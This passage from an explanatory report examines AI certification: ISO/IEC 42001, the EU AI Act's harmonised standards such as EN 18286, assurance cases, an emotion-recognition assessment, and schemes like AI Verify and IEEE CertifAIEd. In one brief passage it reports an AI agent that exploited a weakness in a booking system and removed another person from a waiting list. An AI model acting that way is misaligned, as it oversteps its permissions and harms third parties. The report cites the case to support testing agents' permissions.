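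How auditors are chosen and paid also affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. AI companies also choose and pay their certifiers, so ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves the same conflict of interest. The figures themselves don't carry over, because the Gujarat auditors measured pollution directly and did not certify management systems.

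On balance, this evidence supports the modest claim that ISO/IEC 42001 certification can go along with better results where a company takes the standard seriously and someone outside the company sets limits and checks that they are met. A certificate is weak evidence about any particular company and weaker evidence about a particular product.

### Why the European Commission wanted another standard

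The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up an AI management system, but considers the standard's goals and definitions "not aligned" with what the Act requires. It therefore requested a new European standard instead, which became EN 18286.

ISO and IEC wrote their standard to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", whereas the system required by the Act has to ensure that a provider complies with the law, whatever its objectives are.

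| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Quality management under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Main goal | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the Act |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability and severity of harm |
| What the company decides | The scope, the acceptable risk and which controls to leave out | How to carry out its legal duties |

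The CV company could leave the shortlisting software out of its scope and obtain a certificate for the chatbot alone. It would conform to ISO/IEC 42001, but if it sold the shortlisting software in the EU, the Act would still require a quality management system for that software. The Act also lists subjects the system must cover, including testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company can't leave one of these out by writing a justification, though small firms may apply some of them in a simpler form.

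A careful company could build all of this into its ISO/IEC 42001 system, since the standard requires it to take account of the law. But the certificate would not prove that the company had done so correctly. Autischer and colleagues also note that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act.

CEN nevertheless approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged on 13 March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001, and its members had until September to make it a national standard. The "EN" could mislead a buyer, because it shows only that the European standards bodies adopted the text. It does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act, for which the Commission asked for a different standard. The CV company can still reuse its risk files, test records and internal audits for the Act, but it has to check them against the legal requirements and fill the gaps.

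## European standards that carry legal weight

Unlike EN ISO/IEC 42001, harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity with the law they support. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. By early December 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only one the Commission was known to have cited in the Official Journal for the AI Act. The EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the other standards were late.

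### From a request to the Official Journal

EN 18286 has completed every step. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18286* (2026) gives the start date of its public enquiry, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of its approval and citation.

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission lists the standards it wants and the conditions they must meet | May 2023, renewed on 23 June 2025 |
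| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 agree on a text | Draft dated October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments on the draft | From 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | The national members accept or reject the final text | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Approval | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission compares the text with its request and publishes the reference | 14 October 2026, in Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

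The request comes first because the Act describes its requirements only in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and somebody has to work out what a provider should do to meet that requirement. The European Commission's renewed request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria".

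The request also requires all the standards to share one set of terms and not to contradict any definition in the Act. A standard that defines a word differently without contradicting the Act must point out the difference, and the Act's definition prevails when a provider uses the standard for legal purposes. A company therefore can't replace the Act's meaning of "risk" with the one in ISO 31000.

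Another condition limits how standards refer to other standards. The Commission told the drafters to avoid chains of references, and they may not claim that a clause covers the legal requirement itself if it only points to another standard. If a clause on accuracy said only "apply standard B", and standard B referred to standard C, a provider might have to buy three documents to find out what to measure.

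According to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, anyone interested can comment during the enquiry run by the national standards bodies. People disagree about how open the rest of the process should be, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) adds to the pressure for change.

Every harmonised standard also needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that maps its clauses to articles of the Act. The annex must separate the clauses a provider needs for legal compliance from the rest, and list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. It is worth reading first, because the standard carries legal weight only for the requirements mapped there.

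The Commission uses the mapping to check whether the finished standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. A 2012 regulation on European standardisation requires this check, and the Commission now proposes to replace that regulation, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference. The reference for EN 18286 was published 94 days after the standard was approved.

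### What the presumption does

Suppose that in 2028 an authority asks two makers of CV software how they control the accuracy of their products. By then, a harmonised standard on accuracy exists. The first company has followed it and shows the authority its test records for each clause. The authority presumes that the company has met the legal requirement unless it has evidence otherwise.

The second company has used its own method. The Act allows this, and the method may be better, but the company has to explain how it satisfies the Act. That could take engineers and lawyers months, and the authority may still disagree.

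The presumption can be overturned. If the authority tests the first company's software and finds that it performs badly for older applicants, it can still act despite the test records. The presumption also covers only the legal requirements that the standard is mapped to, so following a standard on accuracy doesn't show that a company's logs comply.

EN 18286 presents a further complication because the Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system. The request separately lists quality management, which is a duty of the provider under Article 17. The Commission nevertheless asked for a standard on Article 17 and has now cited one. A provider that wants to rely on the citation should check the wording of the decision and the amended Act, as well as the standard.

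### What EN 18286 covers

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard's publication, links the standard mainly to Article 17, which lists the subjects a provider's quality management system must cover. The October 2025 draft from CEN/CENELEC has headings for most of them. The table matches those headings to the Article 17 subjects. The official mapping is in Annex ZA of the standard, and the committee could still change the draft after the enquiry.

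| Subject in Article 17 | Heading in the draft |
|---|---|
| How the provider will comply with the law | Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Design and development | Inception, design and development |
| Testing | Verification and validation |
| Data | Data management |
| Risk management | Actions to address risks |
| Monitoring after sale | Post-market monitoring |
| Serious incidents | Reporting serious incidents |
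| Records | Documented information |
| Who answers for what | Roles, responsibility, and authorities |

The draft also has headings for subjects outside this list, including environmental sustainability, which Article 17 doesn't mention, and product documentation. The Commission didn't request a separate standard for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Instead, it told CEN and CENELEC to cover that documentation elsewhere, particularly in the quality management standard.

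The draft's introduction defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. This removes the main objection to ISO/IEC 42001, which is that it lets a company pursue its own objectives. If the CV company chose a fairness target that breached the Act, even a well-run system for meeting that target would not satisfy the draft standard.

But as with ISO/IEC 42001, a sound procedure for testing software doesn't guarantee that the software is good enough. Articles 9 to 15 cover that question, and the standards for those articles are missing. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement from ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped write EN 18286, that the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. EN 18286 can make a provider organise its work on these four areas, but the Commission has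 requested separate standards for the detailed specifications. A buyer could easily miss this and conclude that EN 18286 settles all four.

Article 17 requires the provider to record which technical standards it will apply and, where these are missing or incomplete, how else it will meet the requirements. A company that adopts EN 18286 today therefore has a section on accuracy in its files but must write the content itself.

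The draft of EN 18286 contains no normative references, meaning that its requirements don't include any other document, so a provider can follow it before the rest of the series exists. For the meaning of fundamental rights, however, it refers to an annex of the risk standard, prEN 18228, which was a working draft at the time.

### Who may assess themselves

For most uses that the Act classes as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance, so a standard can carry legal weight without an outsider checking that the provider followed it.

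| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other uses on the Act's list | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd | The provider may do so if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the system's requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product, which also checks the Act's requirements |

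A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a member state. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

The CV company falls in the first row, whether or not it uses any standard. It checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the software, and makes sure that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and toasters. An employer who sees the marking on the CV software can't assume that an outside body has approved it.

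The arguments for self-assessment are mostly practical. The company knows its software better than anyone and updates it 40 times a year, and Europe would need many more notified bodies to examine every hiring tool. But the company has an interest in the result, even more directly than the Gujarat auditors did when the plants chose and paid them. A precise standard would help because the company would still mark the test but no longer choose it, and an authority that later read the company's file could see whether it ran the prescribed one.

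The delay affects biometrics more directly, because a provider can assess its own face-recognition system only if it has fully applied standards for the system's requirements. Applying EN 18286 isn't enough, because it covers the provider's management. If the other standards are still missing when the duties begin, and the Commission has issued nothing in their place, every provider of such a system will need a notified body to assess it.

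### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption as one that follows a harmonised standard.

The Commission can take this route only if it has already requested a standard and the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, ignored the request's conditions or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none likely to appear there within a reasonable time.

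CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so that condition is easy to satisfy. The dispute would be about the "reasonable time". A company that objects to common specifications has a case as long as the standards bodies have nearly finished drafts.

Common specifications would also put more pressure on providers. A company that departs from a harmonised standard has to show that it meets the law, while one that departs from common specifications has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. A company might also have to adapt its procedures twice, because the Commission has to withdraw common specifications, in whole or in part, once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. Even so, a provider with common specifications in 2027 would be better off than one with a draft standard that might change.

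### The standards that are still missing

In October 2026, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date, listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

The table shows the drafts as they appear in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The last column draws on the Commission's request and on *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

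| Area | Draft | What it should give a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | A way to identify risks to people and to test whether the measures against them work |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Methods for checking that data are representative, correct and complete |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | A minimum list of things to record, such as times, versions and users' decisions |
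| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | A list of what users need to know about the system's strengths and limits |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing them, with people where necessary |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Protection suited to the system's risks, including existing security controls where they fit |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Procedures for self-assessment and for assessment by an outsider |

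The part numbers of prEN 18229 have changed, so older documents can mislead. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité divides the standard into two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 and accuracy and robustness in part 2. In the July version, part 1 covers only logging, part 2 covers transparency and part 3 covers human oversight. A supplier that promises to follow "prEN 18229-2" could therefore mean either accuracy or transparency, so a contract should also give the title and date.

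The July list no longer includes a part of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness. It does include prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, but this won't help a company whose software reads CVs. The omission matters because providers need detail on accuracy most. JRC wanted rules that make a provider show why its chosen measure and threshold are suitable, though it did not expect a general standard to give a pass mark for every system. Under such rules, the CV company could not just report that its software agreed with recruiters 95 per cent of the time, because if recruiters reject 95 per cent of applicants, a program that rejects everybody would do equally well.

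According to the request, "accuracy" in the Act means how well a system performs the task it was designed for. The statistical measure of the same name is only one possible way to assess this.

The human oversight standard could make a similar difference. The CV company can easily add a button that lets recruiters overrule a rejection, but busy recruiters might almost never press it. JRC expected a standard to set out how providers test whether such measures work, and a test might reveal this problem.

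JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to how the standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as an informative report that brings no presumption of conformity.

### Why the standards are late

The first request, from May 2023, had a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission renewed the request on 23 June 2025 with a new deadline of 31 August. Ten weeks was hardly realistic for work already far behind, and CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too.

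One reason is that the Commission asked for the standards before the Act was final. Another is that committee members often found it hard to agree on which new standards they needed and what these should cover, as the JRC reported in 2024. Consensus takes time in any committee, and this one had to combine fundamental rights with product safety, when engineers had decades of experience standardising only the latter.

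The committee was also limited in the existing material it could use. A European standard can adopt an international text, which is often quicker than writing a new one, but the Commission ruled out international standards that did not fit the Act's purpose and definitions. In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. That decision made it easier to tailor the standards to the Act, though it probably slowed the work and made divergence from international standards more likely.

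In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, explained in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the standard could skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

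Skipping the final vote can delay corrections to a standard. Suppose a statistician comments during the enquiry that a draft lets providers test accuracy on too few people. Normally, the committee can correct the text before the final vote. Under the faster procedure, it deals with the comment in the next version. The first version could therefore reach the Commission with a known fault, and if the Commission cites that version, providers can rely on it.

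CEN and CENELEC answered such concerns in advance by calling the measure exceptional and temporary, keeping the enquiry open to everyone and promising to start on the next versions immediately after publication. A slightly faulty standard may well be more useful to a company than none, especially if the authorities know about the fault. But the Commission's assessment is the last check under this procedure, so the Commission needs to be willing to refuse a text it has waited three years for. CEN and CENELEC don't seem to have used the shortcut for EN 18286, since its catalogue record shows a formal vote.

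### The new dates

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first group of duties would have begun.

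The regulation gives the late standards as one reason for the change. It adds that member states were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, and that the two delays together made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, some providers might have had no notified body to assess their systems.

Companies that spent 2025 preparing for the August 2026 deadline can reasonably complain about the postponement, because they paid for work that their competitors could put off for 16 months. People who apply for jobs or loans also wait longer for the protection. The case for postponing is that many small companies would otherwise have had to work out the requirements alone, and those that guessed wrong might have had to redo their tests once the standards came out.

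The extra time is shorter than it looks. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft has to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited in the Official Journal by 2 December 2027, the day the duties begin. If the CV company needs six months to change its tests and records, it would need the citation by early June 2027, so the enquiry would have had to start in June 2026. The risk draft, prEN 18228, went out for comment in 2026. Skipping the formal vote could save the later drafts some time, but the Commission still has to assess them.

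The Commission's renewed request expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard must be based on such a request, so drafts unfinished by then may need an extension or another request.

### How usable are the first texts?

Meeting the deadline would be of little use if providers could not apply the standards. JRC's brief lists six criteria for a usable standard. Such a standard should protect people in line with the Act's aims, cover AI products as well as organisations, set clear requirements, work across sectors, keep up with current AI and fit with the other standards.

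EN 18286 serves the Act's aims well. The October 2025 draft has explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex on consulting people about their rights. The draft defines interested parties to include people the system affects and bodies that protect fundamental rights, so a rejected job applicant counts as one, as does the employer who pays for the software. But the annex is informative, so the company doesn't have to follow its advice on how to consult applicants.

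The draft also focuses more on products than one might expect from a management standard. It covers an AI system from its conception to changes after sale, and it defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the rules or causes harm. But it keeps some of the older approach, including the definition of "effectiveness" from ISO's shared text for management standards, which is the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned. This definition measures a company against its own plans, so a company with modest plans can count as very effective.

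A standard is clear if two assessors using it would reach the same conclusion. They would probably agree on whether the CV company has a procedure for reporting serious incidents, but they could easily disagree on whether its validation is good enough, because a standard for all kinds of AI can't specify how to validate a hiring tool. JRC accepted this limit for general standards, provided that they contain firm criteria for the choices a provider makes. For EN 18286, many of those criteria have to come from the standards that are still missing.

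The draft applies to every sector and lets companies add its requirements to an existing system, such as the one medical device makers already run. Its clauses on suppliers and on changes to a system are useful when a company builds its product on somebody else's language model and that model changes. Such procedures should go out of date fairly slowly. The standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity matter more to whether the series keeps up with current AI, because methods in those areas change faster.

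prEN 18228 is closer to what JRC wanted on risk than the international guidance is, because it uses the Act's meaning of the word and leaves out risks to organisations.

Its main weakness is that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable, which the fictional bank could exploit. JRC expected strong evidence, based on suitable measures and thresholds, that a provider has dealt with the foreseeable risks. It did not ask for one acceptable level of risk for every system, and a general standard could hardly set one. An authority that thinks the bank wrongly refuses too many applicants would have to argue from the Act itself, or from a standard for lending that nobody has yet asked JTC 21 to write.

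## Assessing and certifying a single AI system

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 deal mainly with how a company works. An employer who wants to know whether a particular piece of CV software treats applicants fairly needs an assessment of the software itself. To judge how it behaves, the assessor must first decide what counts as "the software".

### From a system to a decision

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, requires a clearly defined "assessment object" before an assessment begins, because developers often build AI into a larger system. The CV software might have a component that turns PDF files into text for the scoring model. If that component garbles CVs laid out in two columns, good applicants get low scores even when the scoring model works perfectly. An assessor who examined only the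 model would miss the fault. The assessor also has to specify the intended use, since a tool that works for office jobs may work badly for nursing jobs.

The assessor next chooses criteria. Fraunhofer's catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor identifies what could go wrong in the system's particular use and derives criteria from those risks. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) describes the catalogue as the most comprehensive guideline of its kind but cumbersome, at more than 100 pages. A developer who wants to check all its data requirements has to go through all six dimensions.

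The assessor then gathers evidence, and what counts as good evidence depends on the system. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, describes an AI agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed this agent. The toolkit, which Singapore released in October 2026, therefore has testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

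Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A management auditor can compare a company's records with its written procedure, but nobody has written down how the CV software should treat every possible applicant. The software's assessor therefore has to generalise from the applications in the test and justify doing so.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and links each of them to evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases, the version concerned with accidents, for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. Suppose the CV company claims that version 4.1 is fair to women who apply for office jobs. Its case might look like this:

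| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting rates are the right thing to measure | A written justification, with comments from applicants | The measure ignores how the software ranks the people it shortlists |
| The women's rate is at least 90 per cent of the men's | The test on 2,000 applications, which gave 92 per cent | The true figure could plausibly be as low as 77 per cent |
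| The test applications resemble real ones | A comparison of jobs, ages and CV formats | The applications are a year old |
| Recruiters use the scores as intended | Observation of 20 recruiters at work | They knew that someone was watching |

The main claim depends on all four smaller claims. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If a company reports only the successful test, the buyer has to assume the other three claims are true.

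The main danger of an assurance case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the case. An AI company that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to assume that its system is safe too. It can at least assign someone to try to refute the case.

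### A trial on emotion recognition

In a January 2026 study, Autischer and colleagues used Fraunhofer's catalogue to assess a real AI system. It is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's mood. The system uses a webcam image of the viewer's face to classify it as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

The group had already tried the catalogue on the installation's original software, work that also led to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). Nobody maintained that software anymore, so the group could list its faults but not correct them. For the new study, they rebuilt the model from its documentation, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

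The team covered two of the six dimensions, reliability and fairness. The catalogue's preliminary analysis had rated both as medium risk. Other dimensions had the same rating, but the team left them out for lack of time.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,700 parameters | More than 300,000 parameters |
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
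| Confidence in its predictions | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (how evenly it spreads its bets) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | No labels to measure it | 69.78% and 66.22% |

The improved model passed the study's minimum of 60 per cent accuracy, which the original would have failed. The study gives no reason for choosing 60. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two models were tested on different images. The team had added a third collection of photographs and halved the number of calm faces, so the second test may have been easier or harder than the first.

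A model that rated four emotions equally likely would give each a probability of 25 per cent, and its entropy would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.386. The original model's entropy was very close to that, yet its first choice was right more than half the time. Its documentation reported only accuracy, so a reader could not have known how close the four probabilities were.

Autischer and colleagues count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. I would be more careful, since confidence is useful only when it matches accuracy. The original model had 27 per cent confidence and was right 54 per cent of the time, so it was underconfident. If the improved model's 78.7 per cent confidence is an average over all its predictions, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. That hardly matters in an art installation, but it could do more harm than the original fault in a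 product whose users act on high-confidence results and check the rest.

To assess fairness, the team used existing software to label the pictures by gender, race and age, because the original data had no such labels. Errors in those labels carry over into the fairness results. The improved model was right for nearly 70 per cent of Caucasian faces, 67 per cent of Asian faces and 62 per cent of African-American faces, and the team judged the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, to be acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61 per cent. The team could not find more pictures of old people and pointed out that they were not the installation's main audience, but acknowledged that other uses would require a solution before certification.

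After explaining that exception, the team concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue for both dimensions. The study can't show that an independent assessor would have agreed, because the same people built the model, chose the pass mark and judged the result. It supports the narrower conclusion that the catalogue made its users look for problems the old documentation had obscured.

The paper states that its result does not establish conformity with the AI Act. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and Fraunhofer's catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor a substitute for the Act's assessment procedure. For a biometric system like this one, that procedure would probably involve a notified body until the harmonised standards are complete.

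Some uses would be illegal whatever the test results. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. An employer could not legally use this model to monitor staff for boredom, for example, even if tests showed that it was fair.

### Three working schemes

Companies can use Singapore's AI Verify, IEEE's CertifAIEd or a certificate from LNE, France's national laboratory for measurement and testing, to show that their AI deserves trust. The grid draws mainly on AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, IEEE Standards Association's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process* and LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*.

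| | AI Verify | IEEE CertifAIEd | LNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company itself or an outside auditor | An assessor authorised by IEEE; a separate certifier decides | LNE |
| What they examine | 106 checks on the company's practices, with technical tests alongside | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | How the company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI |
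| Pass mark | None | The certifier judges the evidence for each criterion | Requirements for processes, none for the AI function |
| What outsiders can see | What the company chooses to share | A public register of certified products | The certification standard |
| How long it lasts | No certificate to expire | IEEE advises "regular recertification" | Three years, with audits after 12 and 24 months |
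| Results so far | 30 applications tested in a related sandbox by May 2026 | Holders include LG Electronics and the City of Vienna | Clients include Colas, Crédit Agricole and Axionable |

The last row can't be used to rank the schemes, because AI Verify has no passes to count and LNE quotes three clients without giving a total.

AI Verify dates from 2022, and an update in May 2025 extended it to generative AI. It has 17 checks on safety and 15 on transparency, but only six on fairness and one on explainability. Some checks require only a document. For example, a company should have a policy on how it communicates with consumers, and the evidence is the policy itself. The CV company could meet that check even if nobody followed its policy.

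The technical tests give harder evidence, but AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit doesn't define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". This avoids an arbitrary threshold like the 60 per cent in the emotion study, but an employer who receives the report has to decide whether the figures are good enough.

Singapore also runs a sandbox, in which specialist firms test generative AI applications that companies already use or plan to launch. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists a hiring agent from impress.ai, Jobstreet's job-matching software and a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors at Changi General Hospital. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, participants publish their test design and how they set their thresholds, but the results stay confidential.

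*Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, a report by the testing firm Resaro, leaves each organisation to set thresholds based on its own risk tolerance. This means the organisation that wants to launch the product also decides what counts as safe enough.

In October 2026 Singapore began accrediting firms that test AI systems. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, and AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that each is accredited only for particular kinds of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* adds that accreditation lasts 12 months, costs nothing and does not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe. The tests also don't cover later changes to a system. A firm has to show technical competence, but also sound finances and a commitment to do business in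 Singapore, which has more to do with building an industry than with the quality of a test.

IEEE's scheme is closer to what most people would expect from a certificate. The assessor and the developer consider how the product could harm or support each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity and fairness. The resulting profile determines which of the four sets of criteria apply. Two products can therefore carry the same mark after passing different tests, so a buyer who cares about bias would need to check that the assessment included it.

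The developer then compiles a "Case for Ethics", an assurance case whose main claim is that the system and its use are ethically sound. The evidence can include technical documents, screenshots, meeting minutes and organisation charts.

A certifier reviews the case independently and makes the final decision, because the assessor may be close to the developer. IEEE Standards Association's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* describes how LG AI Research, an authorised assessor since 2024, supported the certification of ThinQ ON, a smart-home hub from its sister company LG Electronics. IEEE presents the hub as the first AI product in the world to receive the certificate, and Vienna as the first city to earn the mark. IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* explains that Vienna had tried the scheme on software that sorts customer requests.

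IEEE also offers an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" label for products that a qualified assessor has reviewed without the full procedure. IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. A listing costs the company $499 a year, and an upgrade to full certification costs $2,999. The cheaper label may help a small company get started, but few customers will know that "assessed with" means less than "certified".

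LNE certifies the processes used to build and maintain machine-learning functions, not AI systems themselves. Its standard is therefore narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, but it deliberately sets no requirements for what those functions achieve. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate would not show that the CV software's shortlisting rates were fair. LNE has also carried out more than 900 evaluations of AI systems as a separate service.

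Even LNE's clients describe the certificate in different ways. Crédit Agricole, a bank, correctly refers to its certified project method. A manager at Colas, a road-building company, speaks of certifying "notre solution Infracare", which is a product. Customers are likely to make the same mistake.

A certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, covers a single AI application and the uses defined for it. The assessors study documents, interview staff and inspect the machine-learning components, including their protection against manipulation. The company audits the application every year and recertifies it after three years. So far the company accepts only supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples. The CV software might qualify if it learned from recruiters' past decisions.

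Medical devices have an older and stricter system. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market after their makers show the Food and Drug Administration that the new product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, so the regulator doesn't have to choose a universal accuracy figure. This comparison works well as long as the earlier product was good and its patients resemble those of the new one, but CV software has no approved predecessors to compare against.

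### Would two schemes reach the same verdict?

Schemes that accept the same measurements can still disagree, as the table shows for the improved emotion model. All the measurements are real and the first rule comes from the study, but the other rules are invented.

| Rule | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% accuracy overall | 68.19% | Pass |
| At least 60% accuracy in every age group | 45.61% for people aged 70 and over | Fail |
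| At least 60% accuracy on blurred pictures | 54.89% | Fail |
| No more than 5 points between women and men | 3.56 points | Pass |
| No more than 5 points between racial groups | 7.85 points | Fail |

Each of these rules is reasonable. An art gallery might accept the first, while a hospital that wanted to recognise fear in elderly patients would need the second. A certificate with only the words "reliable and fair" could badly mislead the hospital.

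The real schemes differ more than these rules do. AI Verify would produce a report on the emotion model but would not pass or fail it. An IEEE certifier would judge the team's evidence against the sets of criteria selected by the ethical profile, probably including privacy because the installation films its visitors. LNE would audit how the team worked. LNE and IEEE would be assessing different things, so both could be right if LNE approved and IEEE refused.

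To find out how often assessors disagree when they ask the same question, someone would have to give them the same version of a system, with the same intended use, and compare their conclusions. Autischer and colleagues used one catalogue to assess their own model. The sandbox matches each application with a testing firm and keeps the results private. Neither can show whether a second assessor would have reached the same verdict.

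Two projects could at least make assessments easier to compare. The IEEE Standards Association has announced a Joint Specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. A working group is turning it into a standard, and the German initiative MISSION KI has already used it. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the aim is to make test results more reproducible and comparable.

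Two laboratories using a common method could both arrive at 45.61 per cent for older people, but they would also need a common rule to reach the same verdict. Singapore could test fairly cheaply whether a common method produces matching results. It now has five accredited firms and could pay two of them to assess the same application separately, then publish where their findings differed without naming the company.

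## Why AI systems are hard to test against a fixed standard

Two laboratories could still disagree even if they used the same method and pass mark. Suppose a standard allows the CV company's chatbot to give applicants a wrong answer in at most 2 per cent of conversations. Each laboratory holds 1,000 conversations with the same version. One finds wrong answers in 15 conversations and passes the chatbot, while the other finds them in 26 and fails it.

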